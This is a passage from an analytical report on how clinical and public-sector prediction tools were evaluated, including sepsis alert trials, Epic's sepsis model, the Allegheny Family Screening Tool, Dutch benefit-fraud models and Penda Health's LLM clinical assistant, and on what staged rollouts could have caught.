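Overtreatment is a more credible explanation for the rise in *C. difficile*, which is only about 40 patients after adjustment. More testing could also explain it. Among patients with an alert, staff took blood cultures from 60.3% on screened wards and 49.9% on unscreened wards. If they also tested more patients for *C. difficile*, they would have found more cases. But they found fewer drug-resistant organisms on the screened wards, which is hard to reconcile with a general increase in detection.

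The cardiac-arrest result may partly reflect how staff used the emergency line. The analysis plan named cardiac arrest as the outcome, but the published trial counts calls to the emergency team. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* notes that more calls may not mean more arrests. Worried staff may call earlier. If they did, calls to the rapid-response team, which handles deteriorating patients whose hearts have not stopped, would probably also have risen, but they did not rise after adjustment.

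The pandemic is a better explanation for the rise in arrest calls than for the rises in kidney replacement and *C. difficile*. Adjustment lowered the ratios for deaths, blood-pressure drugs, ventilation, intensive care and arrest calls by 12% to 24%. It cut the excess in arrest calls from 64% to 24%, so a slightly better adjustment might have removed the rest. The ratios for kidney replacement and *C. difficile* hardly changed. Either those two rises had little to do with the changes over time that the model measured, or the model accounted for the pandemic but missed some other change, such as a new prescribing habit.

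### When the results arrived

SCREEN did not surface these possible harms in the sense defined at the start. The plan included no interim analysis. The last wards switched in the final two months, and the results appeared in December 2024, more than three years later.

An interim review halfway through the ten periods, when five of the nine groups of wards were still waiting to start, might have helped. By a rough calculation that assumes constant effects, it would have had about a 70% chance of detecting the rise in kidney replacement therapy and about a 25% chance of detecting the rise in *C. difficile*. It could not have established the cause of either, but managers could have looked at patients' drug charts before extending the rollout to the remaining wards.

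### Septic shock in children

*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes a stepped-wedge trial of a machine-learning tool. Its models estimated which children were likely to develop septic shock, the stage of sepsis at which blood pressure collapses. They made predictions when a child arrived at the emergency department and again after two hours. Four paediatric departments switched to the tool one after another over five 10-week periods.

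The departments saw 200,354 visits between March 2022 and March 2023, but only 1,331 involved a child whom staff suspected of having sepsis and who met the other criteria. The main outcome was whether such a child received antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of that suspicion. This happened in 39.0% of cases with the tool and 38.9% without it. There was no clear difference in how many children went into shock (adjusted odds ratio 1.12, interval 0.53 to 2.46).

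That interval allows for anything from roughly half the odds of shock to more than double. The trial provides no evidence that the tool worked, but it cannot rule out a benefit or a harm. It also has the same layout of four sites and five periods as the earlier invented example, in which the usual analysis made a slowly growing benefit look like harm.

The way children entered the analysis may also have biased the results. Of the 1,331 cases, 979 came from periods with the tool, although departments were due to spend an average of half the trial without it. This could be because busier departments switched first. But if the tool prompted staff to suspect sepsis more often, the group with the tool would also include children who were less ill, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. A trial can avoid this by counting every child who meets a fixed definition, whether or not staff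 suspected sepsis.

Staff told interviewers that the tool felt valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using it six months after the trial. Keeping it may be reasonable, since a tool that rarely fires adds little work for staff. But the trial found no benefit, so the tool's continued use suggests that nobody had made keeping it conditional on the result.

Other randomised trials have had mixed results. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2024 stepped-wedge trial in which a digital early-warning score did not change deaths, intensive care admissions or length of stay. It also lists CONCERN, a cluster trial of a score based on what nurses record, which reported 35.6% fewer deaths. But CONCERN took place largely in the hospitals where the score was developed, as Kim and colleagues point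 out in their protocol for the South Korean trial described earlier.

### A staggered rollout in California

Kaiser Permanente, a US health insurer that runs its own hospitals, tried its Advance Alert Monitor at two hospitals in Northern California before extending it to the other 19. Every hour, a statistical model calculates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing unplanned intensive care in the next 12 hours. The system sends an alert when the risk reaches 8%, which produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. In development, the model had an AUROC of 0.82 and a sensitivity of 49%, so it missed about half the patients who deteriorated.

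The pilot began in November 2013. Ward staff could see the scores on a dashboard that updated every six hours. For the wider rollout, Kaiser moved to hourly scores and hid them from ward staff to prevent alert fatigue. Specially trained nurses monitored the alerts remotely, read the patient's record and contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who examined the patient and called the doctor. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) excluded the two pilot hospitals from its main analysis because the procedure had changed so much.

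The 19 hospitals started between August 2016 and January 2019. The first three, which started in random order, were those where managers expected the most deaths and emergencies. Geography and the availability of training teams determined the order of the other 16, so the rollout was staggered but mostly not randomised.

Of the patients who reached the alert threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days at hospitals using the system, compared with 20.4% where it was not yet active. After adjustment for time trends and illness, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (interval 10% to 22%). The researchers estimate that the system prevented about three deaths per 1,000 ward patients. Unlike SCREEN, the study found a clear difference even before adjustment.

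Escobar and colleagues also checked the patients who never triggered an alert, since more attention to one patient can mean less for another. In 504,889 such hospital stays, the adjusted risk of death was 3% lower, with an interval from 7% lower to 2% higher. The upper end corresponds to less than one extra death per 1,000 of these patients. They left hospital very slightly later.

This check is also evidence that the tool worked, because if care had been improving everywhere for some other reason, deaths should have fallen among unflagged patients too. The SCREEN editorialist instead treats a benefit to patients without an alert as part of the alert's effect. Either can be true, but evaluators should decide which one they expect before they see the data, because otherwise almost any result will count in the tool's favour.

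The figures for individual hospitals are a reason for some caution. Deaths after an alert fell in all 19, but the raw rate fell more in the last six hospitals to switch (from about 20% to 11%) than in the first six (from about 21% to 16%). The last six had the system for three and a half months at most, so it would be odd for the programme to work best there. The training teams had gained experience by then, and deaths may have been falling anyway. The analysis also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors, which would lower the recorded death rate most in the last hospitals if follow-up ended with the study. The adjustment for time trends probably removes some of this distortion, since the adjusted reduction of 16% is smaller than the raw one of 23%.

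Escobar and colleagues could not determine how the programme saved lives. Vital signs, treatments and decisions about resuscitation showed no clinically significant differences. Patients were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care, but such referrals improve care for dying patients and don't explain why fewer patients died. The researchers acknowledge that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could explain the results.

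Every hospital also had rapid-response nurses on duty day and night who had no patients of their own. No hospital received the extra nurses without the model, so nobody can tell how much the model contributed. A hospital that adopted the model but could not afford the nurses would have little reason to expect the same benefit.

### Two Korean studies of the same software

Three South Korean hospitals that could not afford a rapid-response team introduced DeepCARS, an alert system that uses four routine vital signs to predict cardiac arrest within 24 hours. They did not add staff. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 164,761 admissions between January 2022 and June 2025. After the launch, cardiac arrests on the wards fell from 0.14% to 0.12% of admissions, an adjusted reduction of 21%.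 Deaths in hospital fell from 1.26% to 1.05%, an adjusted reduction of 15%.

The period when some hospitals had the tool and others were still waiting lasted only from 2023 to February 2024. The researchers therefore left calendar year out of their main model, so the result is close to three before-and-after studies combined. When they matched patients by hospital and year, the fall in deaths remained, but the interval for cardiac arrests ran from a 60% fall to a 32% rise.

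In 2024 a national crisis disrupted South Korean hospitals. It overlapped with almost the whole post-launch period at the hospital that supplied 44% of the admissions with the tool. Kim, Yoo and colleagues note that outcomes improved at all three hospitals despite their different launch dates, which a single national event would not easily explain, but they call their results supportive rather than confirmatory. Four of the nine authors work for VUNO, the company that makes the software.

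The effect is also surprisingly large. A 15% reduction amounts to about 170 deaths prevented, but only 1,240 admissions triggered an alert after the launch. That is about one death prevented for every seven patients with an alert, even though staff did not have to act on the alerts. Kaiser, which had dedicated nurses, estimated about one for every 26. The Korean staff could also see scores below the alert threshold, so some of the benefit might have come from patients without an alert. But the time from an alert to critical care did not shorten by a statistically significant amount, and the researchers did not record how staff responded.

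VITAL-MD, the South Korean stepped-wedge trial described earlier, is testing the same software at four larger hospitals that do have rapid-response teams. Kim and colleagues ended recruitment on 31 March 2026 and were still cleaning the data in October, with the main results due in 2027. VUNO employees are also among the authors. An independent board reviews the arrest rate, but the protocol sets no criteria for withdrawing the tool, on the grounds that it works passively and poses minimal risk. SCREEN gives some reason to doubt that the risk is minimal. Its software also only sent messages, but together with the training and audits, these changed how staff treated patients, and several bad outcomes became more common.

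The trial may also be too small, because it was designed to detect a 40% fall in cardiac arrests among high-risk patients. If the true reduction is 21%, as in the staggered study, the trial has only about a 30% chance of producing a statistically significant result, so a null result in 2027 would not mean that the software had failed.

### Before-and-after studies

Many hospitals switch a tool on everywhere at once and compare the months before with the months after. The University of California, San Diego did this with COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that warns nurses of sepsis. According to Amusa and colleagues, the death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points (17% in relative terms), or 22 more survivors in five months. Staff also followed the recommended sepsis treatment more often. The tool sent each nurse fewer than two alerts a month, and staff acknowledged nearly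 all of them.

A rare, well-designed alert could plausibly help. But the study, which began in January 2021, in the middle of the pandemic, compared 705 days without COMPOSER to 145 days with it. There was no comparison hospital still without the tool during those 145 days, so any other improvement in sepsis care in that period would have made COMPOSER look more effective.

*Digital innovation in healthcare* shows how much existing trends can matter. It used the records of 718,000 patients at four groups of hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, three of which had introduced sepsis screening tools. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower afterwards. When the researchers allowed for trends already under way, the reduction was statistically significant in only two of the three.

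Simple comparisons over time do not always show a benefit. Amusa and colleagues report that after Duke University's hospitals introduced alerts based on a standard early-warning score, the alerts fired more than 175,000 times in a year. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care fell by a statistically significant amount.

Winslow and colleagues' 2022 evaluation of eCART, a score developed at the University of Chicago, compared outcomes before and after its launch at three hospitals. Van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, rate the risk of bias as moderate for both this study and the Kaiser study. In both, hospitals trained staff and changed how they cared for patients when they introduced the score. Kim, Yoo and colleagues report that Winslow's hospitals also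 reorganised their rapid-response systems. Neither study can separate the effect of the prediction from the effects of the changes that came with it.

van der Vegt and colleagues also found that projects which ran both a silent trial and a pilot were more likely to report fewer deaths. This is some support for phased adoption, but they could assess deaths for only five projects, and only one of the reductions was statistically significant. Careful organisations may be more likely both to test in stages and to look after patients well.

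Better-controlled evidence is still scarce. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies relevant to nursing, excluded uncontrolled before-and-after comparisons and found ten studies that evaluated a machine-learning tool or the workflow around it. Some reported fewer deaths, but several of the controlled estimates showed no effect or were too imprecise to interpret.

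### Applying the design outside hospitals

The Colorado and police trials described earlier randomised households, working days or police districts, not the order in which offices received a tool. Los Angeles County came closer to a staggered rollout, since its child-protection offices adopted the risk label in stages between 2021 and 2026. An agency expanding this way could choose the order of offices by lot with little extra effort, and keep calculating hidden scores in the offices still waiting, as SCREEN did on its wards.

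The main obstacle to using this design in child welfare is how long outcomes take to appear. SCREEN's researchers worried about patients who were admitted before a ward switched and were still there afterwards, but expected the effect to be modest because most stays last less than ten days. The Los Angeles score predicts outcomes over two years. If offices switched every three months, an office still waiting for the tool when a family was reported would have it for most of that family's two-year follow-up. The agency would need much longer steps, or outcomes that appear sooner, such as a hospital visit for an injury within two months of the report.

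Police districts are also poorly separated. If a tool sends patrols to one district and burglars move to the next, crime rises in the district still waiting for the tool, and the tool appears to work better than it does. Hospital trials largely avoid this contamination by switching whole hospitals at a time, but a police force would have to leave a gap between the districts it compares, and few forces have enough districts to do that.

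## Evaluations made after full rollout

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when University of Michigan researchers reported in June 2021 that it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases at their institution. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals, had released the model in 2018. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without checking them on their own patients.

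Tools that went straight into full service are the natural comparison for the staged ones described so far. When an evaluation finds a serious fault years after launch, a silent trial or a pilot might have found it sooner.

### The 2021 validation of the Epic model

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an evaluation of Epic's tool using stored scores from nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. The tool's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

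*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that sepsis occurred in 6.6% of the study's 38,455 hospital stays. The model caught 33% of those cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. That works out at about 840 cases caught, 1,700 missed and 6,100 false alarms.

Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had counted the illness as starting when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

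A silent trial could easily have found the problem, because the researchers needed only the scores and the patients' later outcomes. With 1,000 stays and the same share of sepsis cases, a measured AUROC of 0.63 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.71, below Epic's entire range. A large hospital treats that many patients in a few weeks. But the hospital would have had to choose a clinical definition of sepsis and discard the late scores. If it had copied Epic's method, it might have confirmed Epic's figure.

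### Scores that followed the doctors

A second Michigan study, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024), shows how much the late scores matter. It reports results for 77,000 adults, which the table combines with other evaluations of the model's first version.

| Evaluation | Scores or cases counted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic, three sites | Epic's own definition of sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 |
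| Michigan, 2021 | Scores before a clinician acted | 0.63 |
| Michigan, 2024 | All scores during the stay | 0.87 |
| Michigan, 2024 | Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Michigan, 2024 | Scores before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Four health systems, 2026 | Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.65 to 0.84 |

Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the 2024 study, suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect that suspicion. Before a blood culture, the model did little better than guessing, and afterwards its predictions mostly repeated what doctors already thought. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes at two county emergency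 departments in Houston.

Accuracy also varied between hospitals. Patel and colleagues list AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for nine hospitals in one 2023 study. The two lowest figures came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. A pilot at a community hospital could therefore have given a falsely reassuring result for a large cancer centre.

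One problem arose only after launch. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the Michigan hospital paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

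That rise happened partly because the hospitals had cancelled elective operations and had 35% fewer patients. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the previous 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The actual total rose to 1,363, so staff also had more alerts to deal with. The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. No trial before 2020 could have predicted the increase, but the nurses noticed it within weeks and the hospital switched the alerts off.

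### A hospital that tested the same model in stages

MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, Ohio, adopted the first version much more cautiously. It ran the model silently for nine months and then held a randomised trial in the emergency department (Tarabichi 2021, *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*).

The silent run produced fewer than 12 alerts a day. Among patients with a suspected infection, the model had a sensitivity of 89.5% and a specificity of 68.4% for death or at least three days in intensive care. MetroHealth used a lower alert threshold than Michigan, looked only at emergency patients and predicted a different outcome, so its far better figures are not directly comparable. The alert came before antibiotics in only 53.6% of cases, and the sensitivity figure seems to include the late alerts. The Michigan method would probably have produced much worse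 figures.

The trial ran from August to December 2019 and covered 598 patients. The last digit of each patient's internal number determined whether an alert appeared on the department's tracking board and went to a pharmacist, or stayed hidden.

| | Alert hidden | Alert shown | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital | 22.5 | 24.1 | 0.011 |
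| Deaths in hospital | 8.0% | 4.6% | 0.086 |

A weak predictor may therefore still help patients if it brings a doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist together sooner. The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist's involvement as a package, so the model may account for only part of the benefit. The alert did not lead staff to give antibiotics to more patients, and diagnoses of *C. difficile* did not differ between the groups. But at the rate seen in the Saudi sepsis trial, each group would have had only one or two such infections, so the lack of a difference in diagnoses offers little reassurance.

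In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's representative says that the trial ended early because the approach worked, and that MetroHealth then turned on the alerts for all emergency patients. Trials that stop early on good results tend to exaggerate the benefit. Even so, the trial gave MetroHealth evidence on whether patients did better, which the Michigan studies could not provide because they measured only accuracy.

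### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company adopted the current international definition of sepsis with advice from doctors at several hospitals. The new version also lets a hospital tune the model on data from its own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version of the sepsis model on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four health systems, including Michigan and MetroHealth. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, or from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The old version, which ran silently alongside, did worse at every site.

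False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts. Without a blood count, the model is also unreliable in the first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model had missed all of them, it would have caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%.

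Results also depend on whether evaluators count patients or individual scores. A model that calculates a score every 15 minutes has many chances to flag a patient who stays for a week. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the new version when each patient counts once and 0.62 when every score is counted separately. The score-level figure is closer to what a nurse experiences when an alert appears.

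Wong, Currey and colleagues would ideally have tested both versions silently, but the hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts for patient care. Adopting the first version without a trial had made it harder to run a clean trial of the second. The researchers had to collect their data after the new version went live, when the alerts could influence which patients received the tests and treatment that define a case.

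The researchers published their study in February 2026, more than three years after the new version's release. They knew of no earlier external test of it at several health systems. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were already using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan study.

In March 2026, Patel and colleagues published a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the studies they reviewed had tested first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. This is a fair defence of the new version, but it doesn't apply to hospitals that still use the old one.

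### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool helps hotline staff decide which reports to investigate by giving each one a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will be removed from home within two years. State law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the law defines it, so the score affects only the other reports, which mostly concern neglect.

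If a report scores 18 or more and involves a child, staff see a high-risk notice instead of the number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor decides otherwise. Investigators never see the score.

In an April 2024 review of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that before the tool was in use, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The county hoped the tool would make these decisions more consistent. Critics feared that a model trained on county records would send even more investigators to Black and poor families.

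### Did racial disparities shrink?

The most detailed favourable evidence comes from Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Before the launch, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than reports involving white children. Among reports with the same score, calculated retrospectively, the gap was 6 points. The study estimates the tool's effect on such a gap as

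(Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

By this method, the tool reduced the overall gap by 31% and the gap at a given score by 48%. Among investigated families, the gap in removals within three months narrowed by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48%.

The formula gives the right answer only if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. A new policy on racial equity, for example, could also have narrowed it. The researchers therefore also made a comparison with reports that the law requires the county to investigate, which the score could not affect. The result for removals was similar, which makes a general change in the county a less likely explanation but does not rule out a change that affected only neglect cases.

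The study also reports fewer false positives and false negatives for both Black and white children. It defines both errors by whether the county later removed the child from home, so the results are less accurate wherever those official decisions misjudged the danger to a child.

Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county and still work with the county on other projects. The county did not commission the study, and Katherine Rittenhouse, its first author, discloses only university funding. Readers can check the method, but a replication by people with no stake in the tool would carry more weight.

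The county's review also cites an evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, which used a different method and found that the racial gap in investigations fell by 32%. The two studies differ on whether the tool led the county to open more or fewer cases after investigations, and the county calls the evidence on this inconclusive. The review also says that the racial gap in removals shrank by 73%, a figure from a 2023 draft of the Rittenhouse study. The version dated 1 April 2024 gives 48%.

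A randomised comparison at the start could have settled much of this. The Colorado trial had too few Black children to give a reliable answer, but in Allegheny more than half of reports involve a Black child. If the county had hidden the scores for a random half of families in the first year, it would not have needed to assume how the gap would have changed without the tool.

### What the critics measured

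In 2022, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20% if the county had followed the score alone, compared with 9% when staff made the decisions and could see the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this scenario is purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to work without people.

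Both findings can be true. Staff who use the score may treat Black and white families more equally than staff did before 2016, and also more equally than the score would by itself. If so, the benefit depends on staff remaining willing to disagree with the tool, and an agency that made overrides harder could lose that benefit.

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group published an audit that mainly criticised choices in the tool's design. For example, records from jails, juvenile probation and public mental-health services could raise a family's score long after the events, and parents had no way to change that history. Wealthier families who pay privately for treatment have fewer such records. This objection is also about poverty and disability, so a smaller racial gap in investigations does not resolve it.

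Parents, lawyers and social workers raised similar concerns in seven discussion groups with 35 participants. They thought the tools extended surveillance and the money would be better spent on families. The county's review says these concerns did not appear justified and points out that the participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence might have changed some minds about bias, but it has little bearing on whether the county should spend the money on families.

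### Overrides and wrong scores

An early study found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the tool's default decisions to investigate. In later interviews, hotline staff said they did not know which facts went into the score, and some reran the tool with slightly different data to find out. Some felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required, so the override rate doesn't show that staff felt free to override it whenever they thought it was wrong.

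In its first year, the tool showed some incorrect scores because of a technical fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff decisions matched the correct scores, which staff had not seen, more closely than the incorrect ones they were shown. The county takes this as evidence that its staff did not rely too heavily on the tool. Staff could read the allegation and the family's records, which would often have pointed towards the correct score.

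This is encouraging, but Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the fault affected only a small fraction of reports and that the displayed scores were usually close to the correct ones. Staff might do worse with a large error, or one that matched their prejudices. The staff also may not have noticed the fault, even though they compensated for the wrong scores.

If the fault was present from the start, a shadow run would probably have caught it. Developers could have compared each live score with one recalculated from the county's database, much as a hospital can compare a live data feed with its development records.

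The tool still appears to be in use. The county said in 2024 that it would keep developing how staff and the algorithm work together, and a January 2026 paper by Vaithianathan and a colleague describes the tool in the present tense. But the county has changed the rules for using it. At first, staff saw a recommendation to dismiss a report only if the score was below 11 and no child was under 12. By 2024, the limits were a score of 12 or below and no child under 7. The main study of racial disparities used data only up to 2020, so its findings may not apply to the current rules.

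### Other child-protection tools

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, January 2026) studies a large county in the western United States where the software could display risk scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which allowed a comparison. Staff with access to the score investigated fewer low-risk reports, but the effect was small and faded after the early months. A three-month pilot would have measured the effect at its strongest and missed staff returning to their old habits, which only a longer study with a comparison group could show.

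Some agencies use risk scores later, once an investigation is under way. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) examined more than a million investigations in 121 counties, before and after the counties adopted such tools. Investigators confirmed maltreatment about 1% less often overall. Confirmations fell among Black and Hispanic children but rose among poor and high-risk children. The effects also varied between counties, which a pilot in one county could not have shown. The tools did not reduce later confirmed maltreatment, which was one of their aims.

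The most widely used tool of this kind, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, prompts closer review of children it rates as high risk. Illinois abandoned its version in late 2017. The Chicago Tribune reported that the software had given more than 4,100 children at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury. If those percentages had been right, about 3,700 would have died or been seriously injured. The state could have seen how unrealistic they were by running the model on past cases and counting how many of the children with the highest scores had died or been seriously injured.

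Oregon's withdrawal of a screening algorithm is less informative. The state's Department of Human Services stopped using the tool in 2022 after people raised concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note. Stopping it did not establish whether it had that effect, so Oregon may have spared families an unfair system or given up a useful one.

### Dutch welfare and childcare benefits

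In Rotterdam, people outside the responsible agency exposed the harm from a model used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The city used the model between 2017 and 2021, and suspended it after the city's independent audit office warned in 2021 that it could be biased. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model and its training data, and reported in 2023 that being a woman, having children or speaking little Dutch could raise a person's score.

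The reporters found this by running the finished model on existing data. Rotterdam could have done the same before launch, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded that they repay years of benefits, which left many in severe debt. From 2013 it used a risk model to select applications for checks, and not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's risk score. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of parents in 2017. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament kept pursuing the matter, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

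A test on past applications could have revealed the effect of nationality within weeks, if officials had regarded that effect as a problem. It would not have revealed the worst harm, which came after applications were flagged. Officials demanded the full amount back even when parents had made small mistakes or done nothing wrong. A pilot that followed a few hundred families for a year might have shown the debts building up. But the authority was already failing to act on parents' objections, so more evidence might not have changed what it did.

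### Why the cases cannot give a rate

It is tempting to set the staged tools beside the unstaged ones and estimate how much harm staging prevents. Such an estimate would have to compare the share of tools that caused serious harm in each group:

share of harm prevented = 1 − (harmful staged tools / all staged tools) ÷ (harmful unstaged tools / all unstaged tools)

Counting harmful tools can't show whether staging prevents harm unless we also know how many tools agencies launched at once and how many they introduced in stages, and nobody has those totals. Suppose the published record contained five harmful tools launched at once and one introduced in stages. If there were 50 tools of each kind, 10% of those launched at once and 2% of the staged ones would have caused harm, so staging would appear to have prevented 80% of the harm. If there were 50 launched at once and only 10 staged, the rate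 would be 10% for both, and staging would appear to have prevented none.

The published cases are also a biased sample. Reporters and parliaments investigate welfare models that ruin families, but rarely ones that save caseworkers a little time. Researchers choose tools that are easy to study or widely used. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of the first Epic model. Those studies covered about ten of the hundreds of hospitals that had installed it, and the other hospitals may have had better or worse results.

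Tools that fail early often go unreported too, because teams have little reason to write up a model they have dropped. The West Midlands violence model is an exception because its committee papers were published.

Organisations that test in stages probably differ from others in other ways. MetroHealth formed a committee of doctors, pharmacists and data specialists before it showed anyone an alert, and it changed how the emergency department handled sepsis. It might also have done well with an immediate launch. To estimate the effect of staged testing fairly, similar agencies would have to introduce the same tool by different, randomly assigned routes and publish every result, including those for tools they abandoned.

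## Staged introduction of AI assistants

An AI assistant produces language, whereas the tools described so far produce a score, an alert or a match. It runs on a large language model, which is software that has learned from vast amounts of text how to write in response to instructions. It may draft a patient's notes, advise on a diagnosis or renew a prescription.

One of the most detailed records of a staged introduction comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, then spend a year as supervised interns. In February 2024 Penda gave these officers AI Consult, a tool that sends the visit notes, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI model and returns advice.

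### An audit that found no harm

In the first version of Penda's AI assistant, clinicians clicked a button when they wanted advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases soon after the launch. The team found no harmful advice in 99 of them, and the other had too little documentation to judge. This made Penda confident enough to build a second version and test it more widely.

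In a larger review of the same version, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of Kenyan doctors to examine 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The panel judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), most often because it recommended an unsuitable drug. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

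By the rule of three, an audit that finds no harm in 99 cases is still consistent with a harm rate as high as about 3%. But if the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding no harm in 99 cases was only about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. The panel classed 37 cases (2.5%) as major safety concerns. At that rate, an audit of 99 cases would find none about 8% of the time, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. The 37 are also open to dispute, because one reviewer contributed ten of them and a later check found that many were matters of judgement.

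The panel also found 50 responses with invented or inaccurate content. In one, the model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

Harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 of the 115 cases, or 58%. The clinician's first draft contained a safety problem in 547 visits, and the tool helped reduce the risk in 118 of them, or 22%. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because in most of the major cases the model's feedback had either supported a mistake already in the draft or left it unmentioned. Clinicians could therefore count as acting on harmful advice when they left the draft unchanged,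 but they had to change a decision to act on helpful advice.

The larger review came too late to influence the launch of the second version on 30 January 2025, because Penda advertised for the reviewers only that day.

### Faults that appeared in live use

The second version of AI Consult runs in the background at every visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. In early tests, acknowledging one red alert could set off another check and another alert, in a loop. The developers fixed this before launch. They also moved the checks earlier in the visit, because clinicians found it awkward to change a plan they had already explained to the patient.

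Penda then randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and ran it in shadow mode for the rest. It used the first month, February 2025, to find and fix faults. Staff observing clinicians found that the advice was arriving too late because so many visits were now calling the model at once. The engineers rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the tool flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

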